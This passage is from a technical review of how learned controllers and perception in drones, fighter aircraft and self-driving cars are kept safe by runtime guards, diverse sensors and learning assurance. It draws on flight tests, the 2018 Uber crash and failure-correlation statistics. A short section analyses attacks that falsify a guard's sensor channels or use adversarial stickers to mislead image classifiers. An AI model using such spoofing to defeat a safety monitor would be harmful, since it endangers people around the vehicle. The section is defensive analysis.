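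They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. A controller that knows the drone's true position and everything in the guard's set can choose a dangerous action whenever the set contains one. So the highest probability with which any controller can get a dangerous action past the guard is exactly the probability that the set contains one. The proof concerns only whether dangerous proposals get through. A system with a faulty set may still avoid accidents, because an action that the guard should not have certified can turn out to be harmless.

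For a whole mission, the probability of an accident is at most

*Γ* + Σ*ε* + *η*

*Γ* is the chance that the system's true state ever falls outside the guard's estimated range. Each *ε* is the chance that the guard calculates the set wrongly at one step, and the formula adds these up over all steps. *η* covers the remaining risk, mainly that the fallback doesn't work as its designers showed. This is the dependability route in its purest form, because no term describes the learned component, and replacing it, even in mid-flight, doesn't change the limit. The calculation with one dangerous command per 1,000 hours gave the network partial credit, so the engineers would have to justify that figure again after every retraining.

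Because *ε* adds up over every step, it must be very small. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. To keep the hourly total below 10⁻⁹, the chance of error at each check must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which no test could establish. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set by a fixed procedure that engineers have shown to be correct, which makes *ε* zero. The remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of the system's state.

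Singletary and colleagues describe their quadrotor with 13 numbers. If a guard estimated each number with a separate 95% range and the errors were independent, all 13 ranges would be right at once only 51% of the time.

The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that nothing bypasses the guard. Every command must pass through it, and the fallback must take over whenever a proposed command is outside the set. The component must also be unable to weaken the check. A guard that skips the calculation when the network's confidence is high has a bypass, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Using the network's suggestions to make the set smaller is harmless.

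The second assumption is that the fallback works whenever the guard triggers it, provided that the guard's earlier sets were sound. This must hold even for a component that repeatedly drives the system to the hardest states it can still recover from. A fallback tested only from gentle flight does not meet this condition.

Both assumptions are realistic for a geofenced drone, but determining the system's state is far harder when the guard must recognise pedestrians. The theorem also covers only a single gate, so a system with several, such as separate gates for steering and braking, would need further analysis.

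### Other ways to combine trusted and untrusted parts

Runtime assurance is one of several designs aviation engineers can choose from. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how using a neural network as the complex part affects established designs and some newer ones.

| Pattern | How it works | Main difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
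| Single channel | The component works alone | It has to meet the whole safety requirement |
| Active-monitor | A monitor disconnects bad outputs or marks them invalid | The system must be able to manage without the output |
| Backup | The component detects its own failure and a backup takes over | Networks are poor at detecting their own errors |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor switches to an assured alternative | The monitor must catch every dangerous failure |
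| Value overriding | A safe worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | The network may be wrong and report little uncertainty |
| Function modification | An assured step adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | It cannot enlarge a box around an object that the network missed |
| Input partitioning | A conventional channel handles the inputs on which the network is weak | The network gets no relief on the other inputs |

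Input partitioning earns much less credit in a safety argument than a guarded design, although the two look similar. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table covers those where the networks perform badly. Nothing overrides the networks in their own part of the input range, so they need as much assurance there as if they worked alone. The design saves memory and power because the networks use much less of both than a full table would.

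Aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no safety effect. In conventional practice, a level A monitor and backup can allow the complex function they protect to drop to level C. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for doing this with a network:

1. The network must itself reach at least level C, and the designers may claim the reduction only once. If they have already used it for the whole system, they cannot use it again for a part.
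2. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolating the monitor could satisfy the third condition but are unsure whether anyone can satisfy the other two. The first condition conflicts with trusting the network as little as possible. Wan and colleagues' theorem requires nothing of the component, while conventional aviation practice still requires moderate assurance of it, however good the guard is.

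The second condition is easier to meet if engineers define failures by their effects. The drone's guard detects that the drone is about to become unrecoverable, whatever the cause, even though it can't distinguish a misread image from a memory fault in the network. Fenn and colleagues' doubts are more serious for monitors that must check whether a network's inputs or outputs are reasonable. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and nobody can write a specification for inputs they haven't anticipated. Conventional practice also assumes that a monitor costs much less to develop than the function it watches, which may not be true of a monitor for a network.

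### Letting the guard use learned outputs

A guard with no learned components can be too cautious to be practical. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal and others, adds such a guard to a self-driving car. The guard finds obstacles by applying geometric rules to lidar data, and is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. If the driving network misses an obstacle, the guard brings the car to a full stop. But it has no information about lanes, so it also stops for obstacles not in the car's way.

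In Synergistic Simplex, the guard also receives the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues allow the guard to use a learned output only if it is independent of the function the guard covers, here obstacle detection. This excludes outputs that obstacle detection relies on, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the guard. It also excludes outputs that rely on obstacle detection, since these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

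When the guard rejects a plan, it can also send the obstacle locations to the network so that the network can plan again. The guard applies the same fixed check to the new plan, so retrying does not inflate the error rate, as it would if the check were a statistical test.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with ten runs for each arrangement. When they made the driving network miss a parked obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it in every run and the two guarded versions never did. With the obstacle in the next lane, no version hit anything. The unguarded car finished its route in all ten runs, the one with the older guard in one, and the one with the new guard in seven. The guarded cars that finished took about 15 seconds, and the unguarded car took 10.5. In a separate simulator where the car could replan, it got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of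 39 runs.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it is more useful on a divided highway than at a junction. It also assumes that the sensors work and that the lane estimate is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that a car is in danger anyway if it misjudges its lane.

However, their own formulas show that the new guard is weaker than the old one when the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle always causes one unless a guard intervenes, and a lane error misleads the new guard half the time. If both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 10% with the old guard, 55% with the new one and 100% with no guard. In the tests, a single driving model with shared sensor inputs produced both estimates, so one problem such as glare might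 cause both errors.

The lane estimate can also expand the set of actions the guard permits. That violates Wan and colleagues' condition, and a new driving network would need new evidence about its lane detection before anyone could rely on the guard. Synergistic Simplex relies on the network to a limited extent so that the car stops for fewer harmless obstacles.

### What flight tests have shown

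Guards have protected human pilots for years. An F-16 with automatic ground collision avoidance predicts its path over the terrain, and if it is about to hit the ground, it rolls its wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* credits the system with saving lives.

The most ambitious flights of learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test control software. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with learned agents in late 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, although the aircraft's behaviour differed in some ways from the simulations. In September 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per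 hour.

Safety pilots on board these flights could disconnect the AI, and VISTA also has built-in safety trips. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) classes these trips as a second switching guard in its hazard analysis of a planned flight test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots never had to take control in the 21 missions before the dogfights, and Edwards Air Force Base states that they did not need the safety switch in the dogfights either.

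By the rule of three, 21 missions without a takeover show with 95% confidence only that pilots would have to step in on fewer than about one mission in seven. That bound assumes the software stayed the same, but engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme. A count of pilot takeovers also doesn't measure how often the automatic trips activated, which would be better evidence of how often the agents issued dangerous commands.

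Singletary and colleagues tested a guard on the same aircraft in September 2024, this time with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break through altitude limits, a geofence and acceleration limits. This is a sensible test for a guard that must work whatever is giving the commands, because a determined pilot can look for weak points. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The guard completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft inside the altitude limits and the geofence each time.

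The aircraft did, however, briefly exceed its 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g, because the guard's simplified model of the controls didn't match the real ones. The guard also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Blending in more of the fallback would reduce the bouncing but take more control away from the pilot.

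Researchers have also put guards around learned controllers, but mostly in simulation or on small aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a filter to keep a neural network within its limits in a detailed simulation of VISTA. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used drones to demonstrate guarded networks for inspecting a spacecraft, with limits on position and velocity. On the real VISTA, one series of flights tested learned agents and another tested the new guard. These flights are good evidence that each part can work on a real fighter, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate for the combination.

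### What guards miss and what they cost

A guard protects only against the dangers its designers specified. The drone's geofence will not stop it from hitting a crane inside the permitted airspace. In some tests of the VISTA guard, the aircraft lost speed rapidly because nobody had set limits on its pitch or angle of attack. The learned dogfighting agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but their early training had a similar gap. The simulation had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add them before the live flights.

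Defenders of guards can reply that designers need to foresee only the harmful outcomes, which are far fewer than the ways a network can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version of this argument for cars. Many different events can lead to a collision, but in the last second the only useful responses are braking and swerving. The argument is convincing for drones and robots in fenced areas but weaker for cars, where even the list of outcomes is long. One study they cite sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Robotaxis in San Francisco have also obstructed emergency crews without hitting anything, which a collision guard would not prevent.

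Guards can also reduce performance. With the older guard, the system finished one route in ten. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this loss for a vision system that helps aircraft land. The safety gain from combining three kinds of monitor was nearly the sum of their separate gains, but each monitor also made the system available less often. A monitor for unfamiliar images reduced availability only a little on ordinary images, but it rejected far more once the researchers degraded them.

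Nuclear plants make expensive shutdowns rare by adding a layer between the normal control system and the shutdown system. The control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it if it strays, and the shutdown system acts only if both have failed to keep the plant within its limits. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same structure for cars, where a second learned system could change lanes early so that the crude emergency brake seldom has to act. The layers have to be designed together, because the driving system must avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would set off the brake. Sometimes it is easier to change the vehicle's task, since a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track needs a much simpler guard than one in traffic.

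Guards can also cause accidents by acting when they shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, extended their analysis to include such failures in monitored aircraft systems. In simplified form, the full accident rate is

*r* × *p* + *f* × *q*

where *r* is the rate of dangerous commands, *p* is the guard's probability of failure on demand, *f* is the rate of false interventions, and *q* is the chance that one of them causes an accident. Suppose that a guard meets its target of one failure in a million demands but intervenes wrongly once in 10,000 hours, and that one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident. The false interventions alone then cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, 100 times the aviation target.

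Making the guard more sensitive lowers *p* but usually raises *f*, so the most sensitive guard isn't always the safest. A drone that stops and hovers by mistake usually does no harm, so its designers can set a wide margin. An aircraft close to the ground or a car in fast traffic has no harmless fallback. For these systems, the assurance case has to show both that the guard acts when it should and that false interventions are rare.

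## Guards that need learned perception, and what a second perception system adds

The guards in the flight tests got an aircraft's altitude and a drone's position from instruments that use no machine learning and that engineers can test thoroughly. A self-driving car has no such instrument for finding pedestrians, so it relies on a neural network. If the network misses someone in the road, a guard that checks the car's plan against the network's output will treat the road as clear and approve the plan. The most serious objection to the dependability route is that a guard can't make up for an untrusted component if all its information comes from that component.

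### Where things are and how they move

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system's model of the world into two parts. The local model records where everything is now. The domain model describes how those things behave, such as how hard a car can brake, how well its tyres grip and how long a driver takes to react. A guard needs both. It takes current positions from the local model, uses the domain model to predict the next few seconds, and blocks the planned action if the prediction includes a collision.

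Engineers can write a car's domain model by hand, since much of it is physics, and assure it like other conventional software. The local model is harder to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards are assured and use no learned components to perceive the world or choose an action. The geofenced drone is an example. A system is "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on learning, usually for perception.

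Many proposed guards for cars belong to the unassured group. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules meant to keep a car from creating dangerous situations, and REDriver checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize such systems for relying on the same local model as the driving system. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, a plan that would hit the pedestrian can still pass the guard's checks.

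### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, driving itself at 45 mph with a human operator on board. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but then kept changing how it classified her.

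| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The predicted path depends on the classification, because vehicles, bicycles and unidentified objects move differently. The car combined its cameras, radar and lidar by a priority scheme, which made the result change even more often as the preferred sensor changed. The software never correctly predicted where Herzberg was going, although there was enough time to stop. She was roughly 100 metres away when the radar first detected her, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph stops in about 29 metres.

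At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but the design turned it off during automated driving.

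The crash partly supports the objection to guards, because a guard that shared this local model would have checked the car's plan against the same wrong prediction. But Herzberg was in the local model the whole time, and a cruder guard that braked for any solid object near the car's path, whatever its type, might have saved her. The crash is also evidence for keeping an independent backup switched on, since the car carried a separate system for this kind of danger.

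Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber revised the software after studying this crash, so success in this case would be little evidence that it can handle other unusual pedestrians.

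### Three designs compared

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging perception, driving decisions and guards, three of which show the main differences. In the table, an action guard checks the driving system's decisions against a local model, and a backup guard is a last resort with its own simple sensing.

| Design | Source of the guard's information | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
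|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional backup guard | Simple sensors and no learning | Yes | Crude interventions and limited coverage |
| Action guard sharing the main system's perception | The main system's local model | No | An object missing from the model is also missing from the check |
| Diverse perception feeding an action guard, with a conventional backup behind it | A local model built by two learned systems, plus the backup's own sensors | Yes, because of the backup | Only weak assurance wherever the backup doesn't help |

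Engineers can assure the conventional backup because they understand every part the safety argument relies on. With the shared-perception design, they can prove that the action guard applies its rules correctly, but this doesn't show that the car is safe.

A second learned perception system adds only limited assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby still rate the design as unassurable if the second system gives the action guard a separate local model, unless something compares the two models. If both perception systems feed one local model, they rate the design as weakly assured, arguing that two different systems seldom make the same mistake. They give a higher rating only when the design also includes the backup.

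Even then, the system is assured only for the claims that the backup supports. A backup that brakes for obstacles ahead supports a claim about hitting things ahead, but not one about a car approaching from the side at a junction. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a car's backup needs careful justification on this point. The combined design therefore has strong assurance against some hazards and weak assurance against the rest.

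Combining two perception systems is also difficult. Two separate local models disagree about details, and each disagreement can cause a false alarm. Merging them can introduce errors like those in Tempe. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design based on predictive processing, a theory of human perception. The software uses the local model to predict the next sensor data and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the data, the software treats this as a surprise that needs an explanation, such as a white truck that the camera can't distinguish from the clouds. It adds the suspected truck to the local model, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for this design.

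### Backup guards for narrow conditions

A single backup guard has to work everywhere the car drives, so its settings are a compromise. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a micro-ODD, a narrow part of the operational design domain. One example, from their shorter paper, is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". A forward radar with emergency braking would suit dense traffic. On an open highway the car has to detect hazards farther ahead, so conventional image processing could trigger a reduction in speed instead. Because each guard handles fewer situations, it is easier to assure and can intervene more gently.

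Bloomfield and Rushby add the learned selector mentioned earlier because false alarms would add up if all the guards ran at once. The selector's job is simple, but its reliability requirement can still be strict. Suppose the right guard misses one demand in 10,000, the wrong guard misses half of them, and the selector chooses wrongly on one demand in 1,000. The selector's mistakes then cause five missed demands in 10,000, five times as many as the right guard's misses. To cause fewer misses than the right guard, the selector must choose wrongly on fewer than one demand in 5,000.

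A selector's choice is likely to be hardest at transitions, such as a ramp where a highway becomes a city street. A cautious design could run both guards there and accept some extra false alarms.

### When two situations look alike

Wan and colleagues, whose theorem shows when makers can replace a guarded component without repeating the safety argument, also proved a limit that applies to every guard, learned or conventional. Suppose that the driving system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The box might instead be full of tools. Driving on is safe if the box is empty and dangerous if it is full. Let *α* be the guard's risk of approving a dangerous action when the box is full, *β* the chance that it blocks driving on when the box is empty, and *δ* a measure of how well its readings distinguish the two situations. Then

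*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The quantity *δ* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two situations. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both situations and 1 if they never overlap. The proof uses the fact that the guard's approval to drive on is an event, so its probability can differ by at most *δ* between the two situations. If the guard approves driving over an empty box with probability 1 − *β*, it therefore approves driving over a full one with probability at least 1 − *β* − *δ*.

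With *δ* = 0.6 and a guard that stops the car for only 5% of empty boxes, the risk for full boxes is at least 35%. To reduce that risk to one in a million without stopping for more empty boxes, the engineers would need sensors that raise *δ* to at least 0.949999.

This inequality makes the objection to shared perception precise. If the network never detects a certain kind of pedestrian, the local model is the same whether the road is empty or has such a pedestrian on it. For a guard that reads only this model, *δ* is therefore 0, and the guard approves driving on equally often in both situations. Better rules can't fix this, because the guard's input lacks the information it needs. A second perception system may supply that information. Repeated readings can also help, but slowly. In a standard model with random measurement noise, the upper limit on *δ* grows with the square root of the number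 of readings, and it stays at 0 if no reading ever differs between the two situations.

A car can still be safe without telling the situations apart. Its designers can rule out the dangerous one, for example by using a fenced track to keep pedestrians out. The guard can approve only actions that are safe in both situations, such as changing lanes to avoid the box whatever it contains, or it can hand control to the fallback. Each option makes the car less useful, because it goes to fewer places or drives more cautiously.

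### Attacks on the guard's own measurements

Wan and colleagues' limit applies to readings that have not been falsified. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers an attacker who falsifies some of them, and a guard that intervenes only once the system has left a region well inside its limits. With noise-free measurements, and an attacker who can also influence the learned controller, this guard keeps the system safe against *q* false measurement channels if and only if, whichever 2*q* channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity.

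Position sensors on a drone show why the number doubles. If one sensor puts the drone 60 metres from the boundary and another puts it at 10 metres, the guard can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor resolves this by agreeing with the correct one. The drone needs five sensors to tolerate two false ones, so that the three correct sensors form a majority.

A guard with too few uncorrupted channels can still prevent harm by working out every state consistent with its readings and intervening if any of them is dangerous. But an attacker who can push the system towards its limits can then trigger the fallback whenever they choose. This is a nuisance for a hovering drone, but a car forced into an emergency stop in fast traffic is in danger from the stop itself.

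Protecting a few channels can be more effective than adding many. If the channels an attacker cannot reach are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, the guard can withstand false data on all the others at once. This is another reason to give a backup guard its own simple sensors.

Counting channels is harder for perception than for position sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby mention small stickers that make image classifiers misread traffic signs. Every camera on the car photographs the same sticker, so three cameras that feed the same network count as one channel against this attack. A second network may not help either, because some patterns disrupt many different classifiers.

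### How often two systems fail together

Two perception systems can also fail together without an attacker. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing that each system meets its own target takes 30,000 demands without a failure, while testing the pair directly takes 300 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends splitting the joint target into a target for each system, provided that the makers verify independence or include the dependence in their statistical model.

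Independence is hard to defend because some demands are harder than others. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Two networks trained on ordinary traffic could easily both fail in such a case.

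Suppose that one demand in 10,000 is hard, and that each system fails on 90% of the hard demands and on one in 100,000 of the rest. Each system then fails about once in 10,000 demands. But both fail on 81% of the hard demands, so they fail together about 8 times in 100,000 demands. That is roughly 8,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the second system prevents only about a fifth of the first system's failures.

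*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) credits the general model to Eckhardt and Lee, who published it in 1985. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen system, built for the job by a given method, fails on demand *x*. Averaged over all demands,

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared mean is the probability that both systems fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the demands. In the example, the squared mean is 10⁻⁸ and the variance is about 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the probability that both systems fail is never lower than it would be under independence, and the two are equal only if every demand is equally hard.

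Even a slight tendency to fail together matters when failures are rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and the correlation between their failures is only 0.01, they fail together about once in a million demands, 100 times as often as independent systems would. Ruling this out by testing means showing directly that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million, which takes 300 million demands. The assumption of independence was meant to avoid that much testing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence, although testers can gain modest confidence in it.

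Building the two systems by different methods can make them less likely to fail together. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this case, and *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their version to neural networks. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, in which case the systems fail together less often than independent systems would. Suppose that a camera system fails on 90% of demands in one rare condition, such as deep shadow, and a lidar system fails on 90% of demands in another, such as heavy spray. If each condition accounts for one demand in 10,000 and each system otherwise fails once in 100,000 demands, they fail together only about twice in a billion demands, about a fifth as often as independent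 systems with the same failure rates.

This advantage shrinks sharply if just one demand in a million is also hard for both systems. If each system fails on 90% of such demands, the joint failure rate rises to about 8 in 10 million, more than 400 times higher. The benefit of the second system then depends almost entirely on how common these shared cases are, and tests seldom include them because they are so rare.

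### What researchers have measured

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 54% of them and the lidar detector 40%. If the misses had been independent, 21% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but the actual figure was 31%.

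Some of the overlap comes from distance, since faraway objects are hard for both detectors, but it persists at close range. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects, the lidar detector missed 15.6%, and 5.2% were missed by both. If the misses were independent, the overlap would be 2.9%. The lidar detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed, but only 13% of those that the camera detector found.

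The lidar detector still found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed, so the second sensor is well worth having. The miss rates are a poor guide to how often a car would hit something, because Cao and colleagues count each object in each frame separately, while a car has many frames in which to detect an obstacle. They also count an object as missed if the detector places it too far from its true position.

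The overlap at close range looks modest because each detector misses so much on its own. If two systems each fail on 16% of demands, joint failures can be at most about six times as common as independence predicts. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, they can be up to 10,000 times as common. The figures for nearby objects correspond to a correlation of about 0.16. With the same correlation, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together about 16 times in a million, which is 1,600 times the independent rate. Nobody knows whether the correlation would hold for failures that rare, and a safety argument that multiplies the two failure rates depends on the answer.

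Pairing detectors with different network designs can reduce shared errors, but not reliably. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors on images from a driving simulator. A detector from the YOLO family had an error rate of 19.4%, counting both missed objects and false detections. When it was paired with an older YOLO model, both were wrong in 15.6% of cases. Pairing it with FCOS, which has a different design, reduced this to 7.8%, but pairing it with SSD, which also has a different design, only reduced it to 15.3%. If the errors of the YOLO detector and FCOS had been independent, both would have been wrong in at most about 3% of cases.

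These figures assume that the car can always identify which detector is right. In practice, it has to combine their outputs by a fixed rule. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the YOLO detector scored 0.52 alone. Four different detectors scored 0.61 when at least half of them had to agree on an object, but five scored only 0.41 when all of them had to agree. A rule that accepts any single detection misses the fewest objects but keeps every false detection, so a guard that uses it will brake unnecessarily more often.

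Ordinary software has the same problem. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently and found that they don't. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs that AI agents wrote, using various models and programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

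Sensors that rely on different physics can also share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may both miss the same stationary object, because their algorithms sometimes have trouble separating static objects from the background. A radar can keep measuring distances while the sun blinds a camera, but other faults arise before the car combines its sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that delayed frames or a calibration error can corrupt the combined picture, and that a miscalibrated sensor still appears to work normally by itself.

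The best evidence for diversity comes from aviation. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight control systems use diverse software and that, over an enormous number of flights, there had apparently been no critical failure where Airbus had used it. In 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering data from its angle-of-attack sensors, but that algorithm had no diverse counterpart. The accident shows that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. Diversity can work very well, but the makers of a new system can't tell from this record how much it will help them.

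### Why a simple guard escapes the problem

Littlewood and Rushby derived the limit described earlier for a guard that might be free of faults. The limit doesn't assume that the two systems fail independently. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, with no software, so assessors might become quite confident that its design has no faults.

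A hard demand can make the primary fail, but it can't put a fault into the secondary. So, for given values of the two probabilities,

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(secondary has a fault)

With 99% confidence in a faultless secondary, the limit is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one joint failure in 100,000 demands.

The assessors' beliefs about the two systems remain partly dependent, as Zhao and colleagues discuss. Suppose the assessors think there is a 90% chance that the project was well run. If it was, the primary fails once in 10,000 demands and the secondary has a fault with probability 0.001. If it was badly run, the figures are one in 100 and 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives a limit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but working out the limit for each case and then averaging gives 10⁻⁴, about eight times higher. Assessors therefore have to consider what could make both systems worse at once. Littlewood and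 Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can still calculate a cautious limit from three estimates.

The argument allows no credit for a second learned perception system. Its makers already know that it has faults, so the probability of a fault is 1 and the limit is the first system's failure rate. The second system may well reduce accidents, but this method can't show by how much. A geofence monitor, or a radar brake for one narrow set of conditions, is simple enough that it could plausibly have no faults. A claim that it has none must cover the sensors and requirements as well as the program, because an unsuitable sensor makes the guard faulty even if the program is correct.

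### The nuclear ladder

In the nuclear design described earlier, a limitation system sits between normal control and the shutdown system, and the safety claim rests only on the shutdown system. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting diverse learned perception in the limitation layer. Developers would then need to justify only the modest claim that this perception keeps interventions by the crude backup rare enough to tolerate.

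Suppose that the driving system gets a car into danger once in 100 hours. If the middle layer resolves 99% of these situations, the backup brakes hard once in 10,000 hours. If shared errors mean that the middle layer resolves only 80%, the backup brakes hard once in 500 hours. Passengers would notice the difference, but the safety claim wouldn't change if the engineers had assumed from the start that the backup faces every dangerous situation, because the middle layer can only reduce the number it faces, provided that its own manoeuvres don't create new dangers. The claim that hard braking happens less than once in 10,000 hours is also modest enough to test. A hundred cars running day and night complete 30,000 hours in less than two weeks, which is enough to support the claim with 95% confidence if none of them brakes hard.

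This works for a nuclear plant because the shutdown system protects against the plant's main dangers, but a car's backup protects mostly against hitting something ahead. When a cyclist approaches from the side at a junction, the learned layers may be the only protection, so the safety case needs evidence about the learned perception itself.

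## Assuring a learned component through its data, training and measured performance

Supporters of the trustworthiness route point out that some functions exist only because of machine learning. Nobody has written rules that find pedestrians in camera images as well as a trained network does. A car that must recognise a cyclist approaching from the side therefore needs a learned component, and its makers have to work out how much to rely on it.

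Crude guards may also be unacceptable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper analyses two hazards, both of which can be fatal. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes for nothing, the driver has no chance to counteract it. A guard that brakes hard for every solid object would protect pedestrians but cause more unnecessary braking. SMIRK therefore uses radar to detect objects and a network to decide whether they are pedestrians.

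Supporters can also argue that engineers who know nothing about a component have to assume close to the worst about how often it gives dangerous commands and how hard those commands are for its guard to catch. Wan and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem for a guard that can certify a set of safe actions in advance, but a car's guard needs reliable perception to do that.

None of these arguments rules out guards. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), a British professional network, sets objectives for both routes. The objectives for the learned computation mostly concern fault prevention, while those for the surrounding architecture mostly concern fault tolerance.

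### Learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out a detailed version of the trustworthiness route, which it calls learning assurance, in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises learning assurance as all the actions needed to ensure, with enough confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component performs as required.

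Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They break requirements down on the left side, build the software at the bottom, and test each level against its requirements on the right. EASA turns the V into a W because engineers in effect build a learned component twice. They first train a model on their own computers, then convert it into the version that runs on the aircraft. They verify each build separately and go back to an earlier step whenever a later one reveals a problem. The parts of the system without machine learning follow an ordinary V in parallel.

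Engineers first define requirements and an operational design domain for the component itself. This domain can be narrower and more technical than the one for the whole system. For a camera-based landing aid, it might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as well as weather. Engineers might allow the aircraft to fly in fog but limit the network to clear air, in which case something else has to perform the network's function in fog.

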